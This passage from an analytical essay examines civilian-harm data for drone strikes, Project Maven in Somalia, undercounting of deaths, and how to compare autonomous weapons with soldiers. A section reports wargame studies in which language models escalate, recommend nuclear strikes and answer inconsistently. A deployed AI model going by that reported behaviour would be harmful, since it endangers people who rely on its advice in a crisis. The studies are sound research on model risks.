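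The same gap in the data prevents Maven's supporters from claiming a success. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the Maven system, told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to protecting civilians. Perhaps the looser rules would have pushed the share of harmful strikes to one in three, and Maven held it to one in five. Maven may also have made things worse. Manson reports that the first models detected less than 30% of what they should have in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%, but that engineers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Somalia was therefore probably the country they were best prepared for. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than other American wars.

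To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Even then, officers might have kept Maven for the hardest targets, which would make it look worse than it was.

One attack in Syria suggests how software can add to $N$. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from an olive press. Shabibi writes that Maven detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim that he and his friends were civilians harmed in error, and the Pentagon never released the results of a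 second review.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and people decided it was hostile. But without the detection, there would probably have been no attack, and the two men would have got home.

A total of civilian deaths from strikes also leaves out anyone the strikes saved. According to The Intercept, al-Shabaab killed almost 2,000 civilians between the escalation of 2017 and early 2020. The campaign may have kept it from killing more, though nobody has shown how many more. Any lives saved this way would be an argument for bombing al-Shabaab, but not for using Maven to do it.

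### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

Larry Lewis of CNA had access to much better data than Airwars had. In 2013 he compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan, using classified military records of air strikes from mid-2010 to mid-2011. CNA later reported his finding that drone engagements were ten times as likely to harm civilians as engagements by crewed aircraft.

These drones were not autonomous, but their crews were in no danger and still did worse than pilots who could be shot down. So being out of danger, the advantage Arkin counts on in a machine, cannot be enough by itself.

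Many readers misunderstood the finding. In the Guardian article *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft*, Ackerman (2013) wrote that drone strikes had "caused 10 times more civilian casualties" than strikes by crewed fighters. Charli Carpenter objected on the blog Duck of Minerva that journalists were confusing the likelihood of harm with the number of deaths.

According to the published summary of the study, drones caused about as many civilian casualties "per incident" as crewed aircraft but ten times as many "per engagement". The summary did not define either term. In an explanation that appears in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, Lewis defined an engagement as any use of force and an incident as an engagement that harms civilians. In the formula, $k$ was therefore about the same for both kinds of aircraft, and $p$ was ten times higher for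 drones.

We can't tell from that which aircraft killed more people, because $N$ was very different. Drones accounted for only 5 or 6% of weapon releases in Afghanistan during that period, according to Geographical Imaginations. Suppose crewed aircraft carry out 1,900 engagements and drones carry out 100. If 1% of the crewed engagements and 10% of the drone engagements harm civilians, crewed aircraft cause 19 incidents and drones cause 10. In this example, drones cause about a third of the incidents, even though each drone engagement is ten times as likely to harm civilians.

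United Nations figures from 2013 happen to show a similar share. Zenko's *Drone Strikes and Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan* reports that drones caused 15 of the 49 civilian deaths from air attacks in the first half of that year. But these deaths come from a later period, and nobody can calculate a rate from them without the number of engagements.

Lewis could not publish the rates or the numbers of engagements because they were classified. "Ten times as likely" could mean 10% for drones and 1% for crewed aircraft, or 1% and 0.1%. Using drones instead of crewed aircraft for 1,000 engagements would mean 90 more harmful ones in the first case and nine more in the second. Carpenter also pointed out that outsiders did not know how the study defined a civilian or how it had arrived at its explanation for the difference.

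That explanation was mostly about people. Sarah Holewinski, who co-wrote an article with Lewis that mentioned the finding, told Ackerman that fighter pilots had received clearer orders and more training in protecting civilians. "It's not about the technology, it's about how the technology is used," she said. She and Lewis wrote that drone operators and image analysts had received little of this training, and that commanders' demand for more drone flights left less time for it. Lewis and Vavrichek also cite tactics and the spread of drone work across several places, which had contributed to the disaster in Uruzgan. They think better preparation could have reduced the main risks, so they don't regard the danger as inherent in drones.

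This account is plausible, but the two kinds of aircraft may also have had different jobs. If commanders sent drones after individual suspects in villages and jets to help troops under fire in open country, the drones would have had a worse record even if their crews had the same training. The categories also overlap. In Uruzgan, a drone crew misjudged the convoy and helicopters fired at it, so a tally by aircraft type would presumably count the attack as crewed.

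Lewis warned against applying the number elsewhere because it came from one country and one period. He did not claim that the same rate would necessarily recur, but he expected the risk factors behind it to persist unless someone addressed them.

Data from Yemen give some support for this. Lewis and Vavrichek separated 69 confirmed drone strikes from 107 other operations, and found that 27.5% of the drone strikes killed civilians, compared with 7.5% of the others. They call the result tentative. The "other" group includes operations of unknown type, some of which may have been drone strikes. Reporters may also have investigated most thoroughly when civilians died, and so identified drones more often in those cases. One strike in 2009 killed 44 of the 124 civilians in the drone group. Without it, the drone strikes that killed civilians killed an average of 4.4 instead of 6.5, although the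 share of strikes that killed civilians barely changes.

### Deaths that nobody counts

All of these comparisons assume accurate counts of the dead. Military counts of civilian deaths run too low, partly because aerial images miss many of the dead. Lewis and Vavrichek add that when attackers mistake civilians for fighters, they also record the dead as fighters.

On 5 July 2008, in the Deh Bala district of Afghanistan, US aircraft struck a group of people who were walking to a wedding in another village. Local people said civilians had died, but a US military spokesman denied it because the military believed it had hit militants. A US inquiry confirmed dozens of civilian casualties only after residents had found and identified the bodies.

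The mistake that causes a misidentification therefore also keeps it out of the records. If an army used the same software to choose targets and classify the dead, its records would contain no misidentifications, however many there were.

Journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal found evidence that the US-led coalition against Islamic State undercounted the strikes that killed civilians. For *The Uncounted* (2017), an article in The New York Times Magazine, they visited nearly 150 airstrike sites in northern Iraq and found that one in five coalition strikes had killed civilians. The coalition's own figures implied about one in 157, so the rate they found was some 31 times the official one.

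Khan and Gopal's figure of one in five may be too high for the whole campaign, because they worked in a few towns and neighbourhoods around Mosul, and strikes on empty desert elsewhere were presumably less dangerous. But a sampling problem could hardly explain a 31-fold gap. Khan later studied the Pentagon's own casualty assessments for The New York Times, whose reporters visited more than 100 sites. The newspaper looked for patterns across all the assessments, which military officials admitted they had not done.

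The gap was at least as wide in Somalia. By early 2020, Airwars had found 31 events since 2007 with reasonably good evidence of civilian harm, and estimated that 71 to 139 civilians had died in them. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) acknowledged two deaths, a woman and a child killed by a strike near El Buur in April 2018. It had first announced that this strike killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and took a year to correct itself. Until then, it had maintained that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, while Amnesty International alleged 14 civilian deaths in five of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*.

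AFRICOM evaluated 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. A spokesman said that the command could not reach areas under al-Shabaab's control and had other ways to assess the reports. The Intercept (2019) found signs that AFRICOM might be counting every man of military age as a combatant.

Airwars can also be wrong, because it relies on local news, social media and official statements, and witnesses in a war zone may exaggerate or repeat an armed group's propaganda. General Stephen Townsend, who later headed AFRICOM, complained in 2017 that Airwars's assertions were "often unsupported by fact". Airwars publishes minimum and maximum estimates to allow for such doubts, and its minimum for Somalia was still 35 times the official figure.

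The definition of a civilian can substantially change the count of civilian deaths. The New America Foundation, an American think tank, recorded 258 civilians killed by drones in Pakistan from 2004 to 2013 and listed at least another 198 people killed as "unknown". Under the law of war, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. When Lewis and Vavrichek applied that rule, the total rose to 456, and the share of strikes that had killed civilians rose from 9% to 20%.

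### How missing deaths distort a comparison

Undercounting would do little damage to a comparison if it were equally bad on both sides. Let $d$ be the share of harmful attacks that investigators detect. The records then show a rate of $d \times p$, and when someone compares a machine with soldiers, the ratio in the records is

$$\frac{d_m\,p_m}{d_s\,p_s}$$

where $m$ stands for the machine and $s$ for the soldiers. If the two values of $d$ are equal, they cancel out and the ratio is correct, even though both rates are too low. If they differ, the records favour whichever side investigators examine less closely.

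If machines and soldiers each harm civilians in 10% of their attacks, their recorded rates can still differ. Suppose the soldiers hold the ground afterwards, so investigators detect 80% of their harmful attacks, while the machines strike far behind enemy lines, where investigators detect 20%. The recorded rates are then 8% for the soldiers and 2% for the machines, which makes the machines look four times safer. In other circumstances, the soldiers look safer. If the machines store video of every attack, investigators may detect 90% of their harmful attacks, but only 30% of those by patrols that shoot people on empty roads. The recorded rates are then 9% for the machines and 3% for the soldiers.

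Lewis's comparison could contain both kinds of bias. A drone can stay over the target and film the aftermath, which might have revealed more of the harm drones did and exaggerated the difference. But if crewed aircraft more often supported troops on the ground, those troops could have inspected the bodies and found more of the harm crewed aircraft did, in which case the true difference would be more than tenfold. Lewis had the best records available, and outsiders can't tell which effect was larger without them.

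Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations and his colleague Amelia Mae Wolf argued that drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia were far less precise than crewed air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Just Security objected that they used the Pentagon's exceptionally low count of civilian deaths only for Iraq and Syria, which made crewed aircraft look safer than they were. It also objected that they compared single bombs and missiles with whole drone strikes, although one drone strike often involves several missiles.

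Zenko then repeated the comparison using official figures for both kinds of campaign. The US government said that 473 strikes outside its main war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants, or about 0.19 per strike using the midpoint of the range. This comparison is more consistent, but it removes the bias only if the government missed the same share of deaths in both kinds of campaign. Holewinski thought US forces could investigate much more easily in Afghanistan than in places like Pakistan and Yemen, where often "the only information you're really getting is from the drone".

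Monitors overestimate $p$ if they hear about a strike mainly when somebody dies, because they overlook harmless strikes. A change in reporting over time can also look like a change in conduct. If Somali journalists and families had better phones and more outside attention after 2017, part of the rise that Airwars recorded came from better counting. But the true rise was larger than the recorded one if al-Shabaab made it harder to report from its territory.

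Official data on Somalia have since become even scarcer. After Trump again loosened the rules, AFRICOM carried out 124 strikes there in 2025, more than under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined, according to DeCamp's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). That year the command also stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm. DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports that the command had acknowledged another 106 strikes in 2026 by 3 December, and that its announcements typically gave little more than the place and the intended target.

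People outside the military still document some of the deaths. The Guardian investigated strikes on the town of Jamaame in November 2025 and concluded that they had killed 12 civilians, eight of them children, according to DeCamp's *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (2026). The newspaper also reported a covert drone campaign by the United States and the United Arab Emirates in Puntland, in the north-east, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). If AFRICOM's list omits those strikes, even its count of attacks is too low. The number of attacks is the only one of the three numbers in the formula for which the command still publishes figures.

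## Whether autonomous weapons make the use of force more likely

An armed force might attack more often because software finds targets faster, and also because autonomous weapons put fewer of its own soldiers at risk. Leaders hold back from attacking partly because their soldiers may die. Critics conclude that autonomous weapons will lead governments to use force more often or for longer, so total harm may rise even if each attack kills fewer civilians.

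Every step of this argument is open to doubt. Leaders also hold back from using force because of the expense, fear of retaliation or doubts about winning, and those reasons remain when soldiers are safe. Autonomy may add little safety for an army that already has remote-controlled drones. A leader who feels freer to use force might also use it on a small scale in place of something worse.

The argument also covers a government's decisions to widen or prolong a war, or to turn its weapons on its own people, as well as its decision to start one. Müller accepts that autonomous weapons could make wars more likely. He thinks they lower the political hurdles especially for military action short of war, and that they make it easier to keep a low-level war going, particularly against a much weaker enemy.

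There is little evidence that a country fights longer wars when fewer of its soldiers die. The American campaign in Somalia has lasted almost two decades and few Americans have died in it, which fits what Müller says, but it may have lasted because nobody has defeated al-Shabaab. Soldiers' deaths can also prolong a war, if leaders feel they can't let those soldiers have died for nothing.

### Casualties and public support

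Researchers often test the argument with survey experiments. They describe the same military operation to all participants, but tell some that drones will carry it out and others that soldiers will. Walsh and Schulzke, in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, ran a series of these experiments with Americans and found that drones had "important but nuanced effects" on support. Other studies also found that people support military action more when it puts no soldiers at risk.

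Walsh later came to doubt this. Someone who reads that the president chose drones may also guess, for example, that the conflict would be especially dangerous for ground troops, so the answers may partly reflect a different imagined war. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, therefore ran three new experiments in which participants believed that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Support for force no longer differed between the two.

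This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that safer weapons make the public more willing to support war. An experiment can miss a small effect, and reading about imaginary soldiers is very different from seeing real funerals on the news for months.

*Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh, 2013) found that people tolerate civilian deaths less when the attacker uses precision weapons, because they expect such weapons to spare civilians. That could restrain a government with autonomous weapons, but only if voters hear about the deaths, and the US military acknowledged very few of the civilian deaths it caused in Somalia.

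*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies which found that US presidents, national security officials and the public were all more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. It describes an emerging consensus that drones make states more willing to start using force. But if a president sends a drone in place of a jet that would have been sent anyway, the number of attacks stays the same.

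The United States has carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and it is very unlikely that it would have sent ground troops for each one. But it might have used jets or cruise missiles instead, and the increase in strikes in Somalia after 2017 followed a loosening of the rules. According to the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023), armed drones "may lower political thresholds" by giving the government that uses them the impression of lower risk.

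### When the enemy shoots down a drone

Uncrewed aircraft may make confrontations easier to start but also easier to contain. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million. President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone," and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

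These incidents differed in other ways too, so Lin-Greenberg designed a wargame in which only the aircraft changed. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan an American response. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams heard that it was a Predator drone, and the other three heard that it was a plane whose crew of four had died.

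None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. The sample is tiny, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the same three teams would have proposed strikes whichever type of aircraft they lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group.

The teams that lost a drone joked about it, and one concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried about looking weak, and they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. Two of the teams that lost a crew wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies, which could have led to more fighting.

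Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar incident. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers had saved the pilot. So officers seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious even if nobody dies.

The wargame can't show what a president would do under pressure from voters, or how officers from other countries would respond. It also starts after somebody has sent the drone. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more inclined to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation. He also expects a state that keeps losing drones to eventually run out of patience.

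*The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk about Erik Lin-Greenberg's book, reports his view that drones make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. Whether that is an improvement depends on the size of each effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crewed aircraft lead to 10 confrontations in a decade, each with a 10% chance of becoming a war. That gives one war on average. If drones lead to 25 confrontations with a 5% chance each, the average rises to 1.25 wars. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that the chance per confrontation falls, but they don't measure by how much, and they can't show how many more confrontations there would be.

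Losing an autonomous weapon should anger its owner about as little as losing a remote-controlled drone, because neither has a crew. But if an autonomous weapon sinks the wrong ship, the side it attacked has deaths to avenge and may not believe that nobody ordered the attack.

### Müller's reply and the example of body armour

Müller replies that the argument that war becomes more likely when it endangers fewer of a country's own soldiers applies to any weapon that acts at a distance. He writes that Goliath probably thought David's sling was unfair, and that a church council banned archery against fellow Christians in 1139. Remote-controlled drones already keep their pilots out of danger, so he thinks autonomy makes a minimal difference to the risk of war.

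Anyone who rejects autonomous weapons because keeping soldiers safe makes force easier to use has the same reason to reject remote-controlled drones, which also keep soldiers safe. But a critic can consistently say that remote-controlled drones already made force too easy to use and that autonomous weapons would make it easier still.

Autonomy also removes limits unrelated to soldiers' deaths. If each drone needs its own pilot, an army with 100 pilots can attack with only about 100 drones at once, and jamming the radio links can stop them. The ten drones that Ukraine sent towards Bakhmut in 2024 needed neither pilots nor a radio link. If autonomous weapons make force more common, the main reason may be that they need fewer people, and the surveys about casualties wouldn't measure that effect.

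A related reply is that the same objection would apply to anything that protects soldiers. Body armour, armoured vehicles and field hospitals reduce soldiers' deaths, and hardly anyone wants to ban them in case they make governments reckless. It would be wrong to keep soldiers in danger just to make their leaders more cautious. It would be better to restrain the leaders directly, for example by requiring a vote in parliament before an attack.

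I find no answer to this in the casualty figures, because it is a point about what governments owe their soldiers.

Autonomous weapons could still make governments more willing to use force than armour does. Armour makes soldiers' deaths rarer, while machines can replace the soldiers altogether, and the difference between a few deaths and none may matter a great deal politically. A government's duty to protect its soldiers in a war is also no reason to fight a war it could have avoided. But fear of casualties can stop a government from intervening against a massacre, so reducing the risk to its soldiers would sometimes save lives.

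Müller's point that the risk of war falls once both sides are armed alike doesn't apply when a government uses the weapons against its own people, because protesters won't acquire similar weapons. A ruler who wants to crush a protest also has more reason to worry that his soldiers will refuse orders, as they did in Petrograd in 1917, than that they will die. The case against using autonomous weapons for repression therefore rests on the weapons obeying orders that soldiers might refuse, which neither the surveys nor the wargames tested.

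### Language models in simulated crises

Machines could also make war more or less likely by advising the people who decide whether to fight. Machines feel no fear or anger, but their advice in a crisis may not be calmer than a person's. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the US military made an early attempt to replace human wargame players with computer models, play became more "rational" but also involved more nuclear weapons.

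In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. One model played all eight countries in each simulation. The researchers ran ten simulations per model from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, and added up the scores.

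The table gives the results from the neutral start. All five models date from 2023, and GPT-4-Base lacks the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Llama 2 | 2.6% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

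The percentages of violent and nuclear actions are more informative than the score, which can be misleading because it rises with the number of actions and counts moves such as military build-ups. GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions as Llama 2 and scored more than twice as high, although Llama 2 launched attacks and GPT-4 never did.

No model significantly reduced tensions over the 14 days, and some simulations escalated suddenly. But the researchers had given some of the countries conflicting goals, and they didn't run the same game with people for comparison. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it", but companies normally train models further before selling them.

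Instructions also make a large difference. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they added fewer than 50 words telling it to consider de-escalation, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it stopped using nuclear weapons. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But a short instruction could presumably also make a model more aggressive, and a government that wants to look tough might add one.

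### A comparison with 214 experts

Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human players in a wargame. They asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, released between 2022 and 2024, simulate teams playing the same game.

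The models chose many of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did: 16 for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let the new weapon pick targets automatically.

The experts also often chose aggressive actions. Among teams that made a de-escalatory choice in the first move, 65% of the human teams chose something aggressive in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The gap between the experts and GPT-4 could be due to chance. The paper concludes that models "can be more aggressive", which is milder than some later summaries of it.

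GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the researchers included the president's instructions, which ranked the lives of American service members first and avoiding escalation third. At least in this model's answers, then, concern for one's own soldiers can lead to more force as well as less. This bears directly on the argument that autonomous weapons make force more likely by putting fewer soldiers at risk.

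The simulated discussions were poor. The advisers rarely disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their recommendations. A leader who used such a model to get a range of opinions would mostly get the same opinion.

### Payne's nuclear crises

The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2025, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

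At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but two of those cases came from the accident rule, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a slightly or considerably less extreme action. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing.

Deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. It was cautious in games without one and lost all four against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. An army that tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

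The design probably encouraged some of this. The games had winners and losers, players in some scenarios were told that the opportunity might not come again, and no player had to live with the consequences. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so we can't attribute the whole change to time pressure. Payne had no human players for comparison.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a newer study, found far less nuclear use. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on nuclear policy questions. In 76 crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional or nuclear force, or to use it. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, though they threatened to in 8% to 22%.

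Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model that used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns would use them at least once in about 28% of games that long. But GPT-5.2 used them in 64% of its games, so the repeated contest, the pressure to win and the accidents probably account for much of the rest of the gap.

The answers in the newer study were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, although real differences in nuclear policy could justify some of that gap. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend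 Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

### What a simulated crisis can show

Nobody can turn these percentages into the probability of a real war. Human wargames have the same problem, since people may take more risks when nobody will die. Simulations are better for comparing conditions, such as crewed planes and drones, or games with and without a deadline. They can also reveal faults that would matter in any crisis. For example, an adviser that recommends a nuclear threat on one run and restraint on the next is unreliable, whatever the right answer is.

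The studies also tested models on their own, while governments are more likely to use them as advisers. A president might have the sense to ignore a reckless recommendation, or might be tired and accept it because of automation bias. To measure the effect of AI advice, researchers would have to give some human teams an AI adviser and others none, and compare their decisions.

Payne suggests that models may treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools partly because they don't feel the fear that helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. If so, the lack of fear that Arkin valued in battlefield robots could be dangerous in a model that advises a head of government. But Payne also suggests that people may have avoided nuclear war by luck, since the record covers only about 80 years.

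## What the machine should be compared with

Several of the experiments on language models in simulated crises had no human players, so nobody can say whether people would have shown more restraint. Nobody has systematically compared autonomous weapons with soldiers either. Yet supporters and critics of these weapons agree that the central question is whether machines can follow the law of war better than soldiers, as Trabucco and Heller point out in *Beyond the Ban*.

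Anyone comparing the harms of human and machine decision-makers would first have to choose a baseline, meaning the alternative to the machine, and that choice can decide the result.

### One drone and six baselines

Suppose an army is considering a drone that finds and attacks armed pickup trucks without an operator, and the drone kills nine civilians in 100 attacks. The table compares this record with six baselines. All the numbers are invented.

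| Baseline | Civilians killed in 100 attacks | Is the drone at least as safe? | Question the baseline helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average soldiers attacking the same trucks | 12 | Yes | Would civilians be safer if the army changed nothing else? |
| The best-trained soldiers | 7 | No | Should the army spend the money on training? |
| A reasonable commander | No fixed number | Not in three attacks that such a commander would have refused | Was the attack lawful, and is the commander to blame? |
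| Soldiers with the drone's sensors and AI warnings | 5 | No | Should the army buy the weapon or only the software? |
| The artillery that the drone would replace | 20 | Yes | Should the army retire the artillery? |
| No attack | 0 | No | Should the army use force at all? |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the drone kills 25% fewer civilians than soldiers do and 55% fewer than artillery does. A critic could truthfully reply that it kills 80% more than soldiers with good warning software would.

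### Average soldiers and the best-trained ones

Arkin usually compares machines with average soldiers. This makes sense if those soldiers would otherwise carry out the attacks, but the comparison should then include the conditions in which they work. Trabucco and Heller collect research showing that noise, heat, lack of sleep and stress make soldiers perform worse. Gunners who expect to meet the enemy tend to take an unknown vehicle for an enemy one. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to see a gun in someone else's hand. A test on rested volunteers would therefore make soldiers look better than they are in battle.

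Trabucco and Heller expect machines to be free of these weaknesses. They are clearly right about heat and sleep, but software trained mostly on pictures of battlefields may also identify too many people as enemies.

An average can hide large differences between units. If nine units kill eight civilians each per 100 attacks and a tenth unit kills 48, the average is 12. The drone kills nine, which is fewer than the average but more than nine of the ten units. Bringing the tenth unit up to the standard of the others would save more civilians than replacing all ten with drones.

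The average can also get worse over time. If US forces become less careful after the cuts to the Pentagon's civilian protection programme, a machine could pass a test in 2027 that it would have failed in 2024, without having improved. The law professor Margulies proposes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that armies set goals based on best practices and try to preserve or restore their own best past performance. Applying this to a machine would mean comparing it with something like ISAF's record after its reforms in Afghanistan.

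The main argument against this stricter baseline is that the best-trained soldiers can't be everywhere. A commander who has to choose tonight between conscripts and a drone can't use an excellent battalion in another province. But armies take years to buy a new weapon, which is long enough to train people, so the best-trained force is still a fair baseline for procurement decisions.

### The reasonable commander

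Lawyers judge an attack by asking whether a reasonable commander would have gone ahead given the information reasonably available, not by comparing casualty rates. For an autonomous weapon, this question is about the person who launches it, who ought to know how often it makes mistakes and where. Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that one should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user, rather than whether it is reliable in general. Launching a tank-hunting drone could be reasonable over an empty desert but reckless over a town full of lorries.

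This is the only one of the six baselines that the law already applies to every attack, and under it people aren't at fault for things they couldn't have known. But it permits a lot of avoidable harm. In Margulies's example, a planner has to work with low-resolution video because of a preventable failure in the army's supply system. The planner breaks the law only if a reasonable commander would have found the video too unclear to tell fighters from civilians. Margulies thinks the state has a separate duty to correct such failures, as part of its obligation to take "constant care" to spare civilians.

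Comparing casualty rates might reveal these failures, which an army would miss if it only checked whether each launch was lawful. Casualty rates are much less useful for deciding whom to blame, because they can depend on luck as well as on how careful an officer was.

### Replacing a weapon or adding an attack

The old weapon is a natural baseline for an army buying a new one, and the drone in the table is much safer than the artillery. But the army decides which weapon the drone is supposed to replace, and it may pick the most harmful one it has. A guided missile aimed by a person might be safer than both the drone and the artillery.

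The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) compares autonomous weapons with remote-controlled ones such as drones. It argues that states are obliged to use autonomous weapons once they follow the law of war as well as remote-controlled ones do on average, because fewer people would then suffer psychological harm or carry moral guilt. This is a good reason to prefer autonomous weapons if civilians are equally safe with both. But Larry Lewis found that drone engagements in Afghanistan were much more likely to harm civilians than crewed ones. An autonomous weapon that only matched the average drone there would have met the blog's standard while being just as dangerous to civilians as the drone.

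Comparing the machine with no attack matters when the machine enables attacks the army would not otherwise carry out. Suppose soldiers would have made only 60 of the drone's 100 attacks. At their rate of 12 deaths per 100 attacks, they would have killed about seven civilians. The drone kills nine, so it raises the total even though it kills fewer civilians per attack. It lowers the total only if soldiers would have made more than 75 of the attacks. Nobody has published such figures for Somalia, which is one reason it is so hard to tell what Maven did there.

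The death toll without an attack isn't always zero, though. If the trucks were on their way to shell a village, letting them go could lead to more deaths than attacking them. This baseline also can't help anyone choose between two weapons, because any weapon that ever kills a civilian does worse than not attacking. It belongs in decisions about whether to fight, and anyone making those decisions has to count the people an attack might protect.

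### A soldier with the same software

Arguments for autonomous weapons often give the machine excellent sensors and compare it with a soldier who has none of them. In their report for CNA, Lewis and Ilachinski propose using AI to warn people instead, and suggest four tools to start with:

- A program watches the area around the target and alerts the crew when more people appear.
- A program compares the images behind the estimate of civilian harm with newer ones and points out changes, such as an extra car outside a house.
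- A program notices that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew was following before.
- A program recognises protective symbols such as the red cross. Australian forces have already tried this in field experiments.

Fighters may be misusing the red cross, so the symbol doesn't prove that the law still protects a building, and the program can only prompt someone to look again.

Lewis and Ilachinski also asked whether AI could have averted the Kabul strike of August 2021. They thought an alert about people arriving might have given the team more time to examine the scene, perhaps with an automatic pause before the launch. They also suggested software that builds a picture of ordinary civilian life, including places such as aid offices, which analysts tend to leave out. Zemari Ahmadi's car had reportedly stopped at the aid organisation's premises that day. Lewis and Ilachinski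 wrote while the military was still investigating, and they claimed only that such tools might have helped.

These tools would have saved different people. Children were visible two minutes before the launch, so an alert might have saved them if somebody had acted on it. But a team that still took Ahmadi for a bomber could have waited for the children to leave and then killed him. Only the information about his workplace could have corrected the mistake about who he was. The alert about swapped vehicles would probably not have gone off, because the team seems to have followed the same car all day.

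If a machine can tell civilians from fighters well enough to attack by itself, it can also warn a person who is about to attack a civilian. A trial in which the machine beats unaided soldiers is therefore a good reason to buy its recognition software, but doesn't justify removing the soldiers. They may know about things that aren't in the software's data, such as a wedding in the next village, so the two together might catch mistakes that either would make alone.

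Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that people are sometimes too slow. CNA's 2018 report on human control, also by Lewis, gives the example of supersonic missiles that fly just above the sea and leave a ship very little time to defend itself. Warning a sailor would not help in that case. But few civilians are at risk when a ship shoots at a missile, and many attacks that do endanger civilians are much less urgent, as with the school in Minab, which could not move.

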